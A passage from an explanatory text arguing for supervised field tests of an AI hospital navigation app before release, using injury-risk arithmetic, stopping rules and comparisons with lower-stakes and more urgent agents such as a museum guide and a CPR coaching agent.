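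Releasing the app untested exposes more people to its faults, with less supervision, than testing it does. Suppose the app has an unknown fault that injures one visitor in 500, and that escorts prevent nine in ten of these injuries. The 300 supervised walks would then cause 0.06 injuries on average, while an untested release to 1,000 visitors a day would cause an average of two a day until somebody traced them to the app. Unlike ordinary visitors, the participants in the walks have also agreed to take part and know that the directions may be wrong.

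However, the 300 walks have only a 45 per cent chance of revealing that fault. A pilot with 3,000 guided visitors would almost certainly reveal it, but without escorts somebody would probably get hurt. The stopping rule keeps the number of people hurt small. Some hazards are too dangerous to include even in a supervised walk, and the FDA recommends studying such situations by analysis. The hospital can test whether the directions lead people into the path of ambulances by closing the bay for an hour and watching which door they choose.

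The argument for field tests is weaker when little can go wrong or when waiting is itself dangerous. A museum guide whose worst mistake is sending someone to the wrong gallery could reasonably go from the simulator to release with a feedback button. Delaying a hospital navigation agent by three months does little harm, because visitors who get lost mostly lose a few minutes. An agent that coaches bystanders through chest compressions might save lives in that time, or cause deaths if its instructions are worse than the dispatcher's. That urgency is a reason to test faster, with more training dummies and more participants at once, but it doesn't justify leaving out the comparison with the dispatcher.
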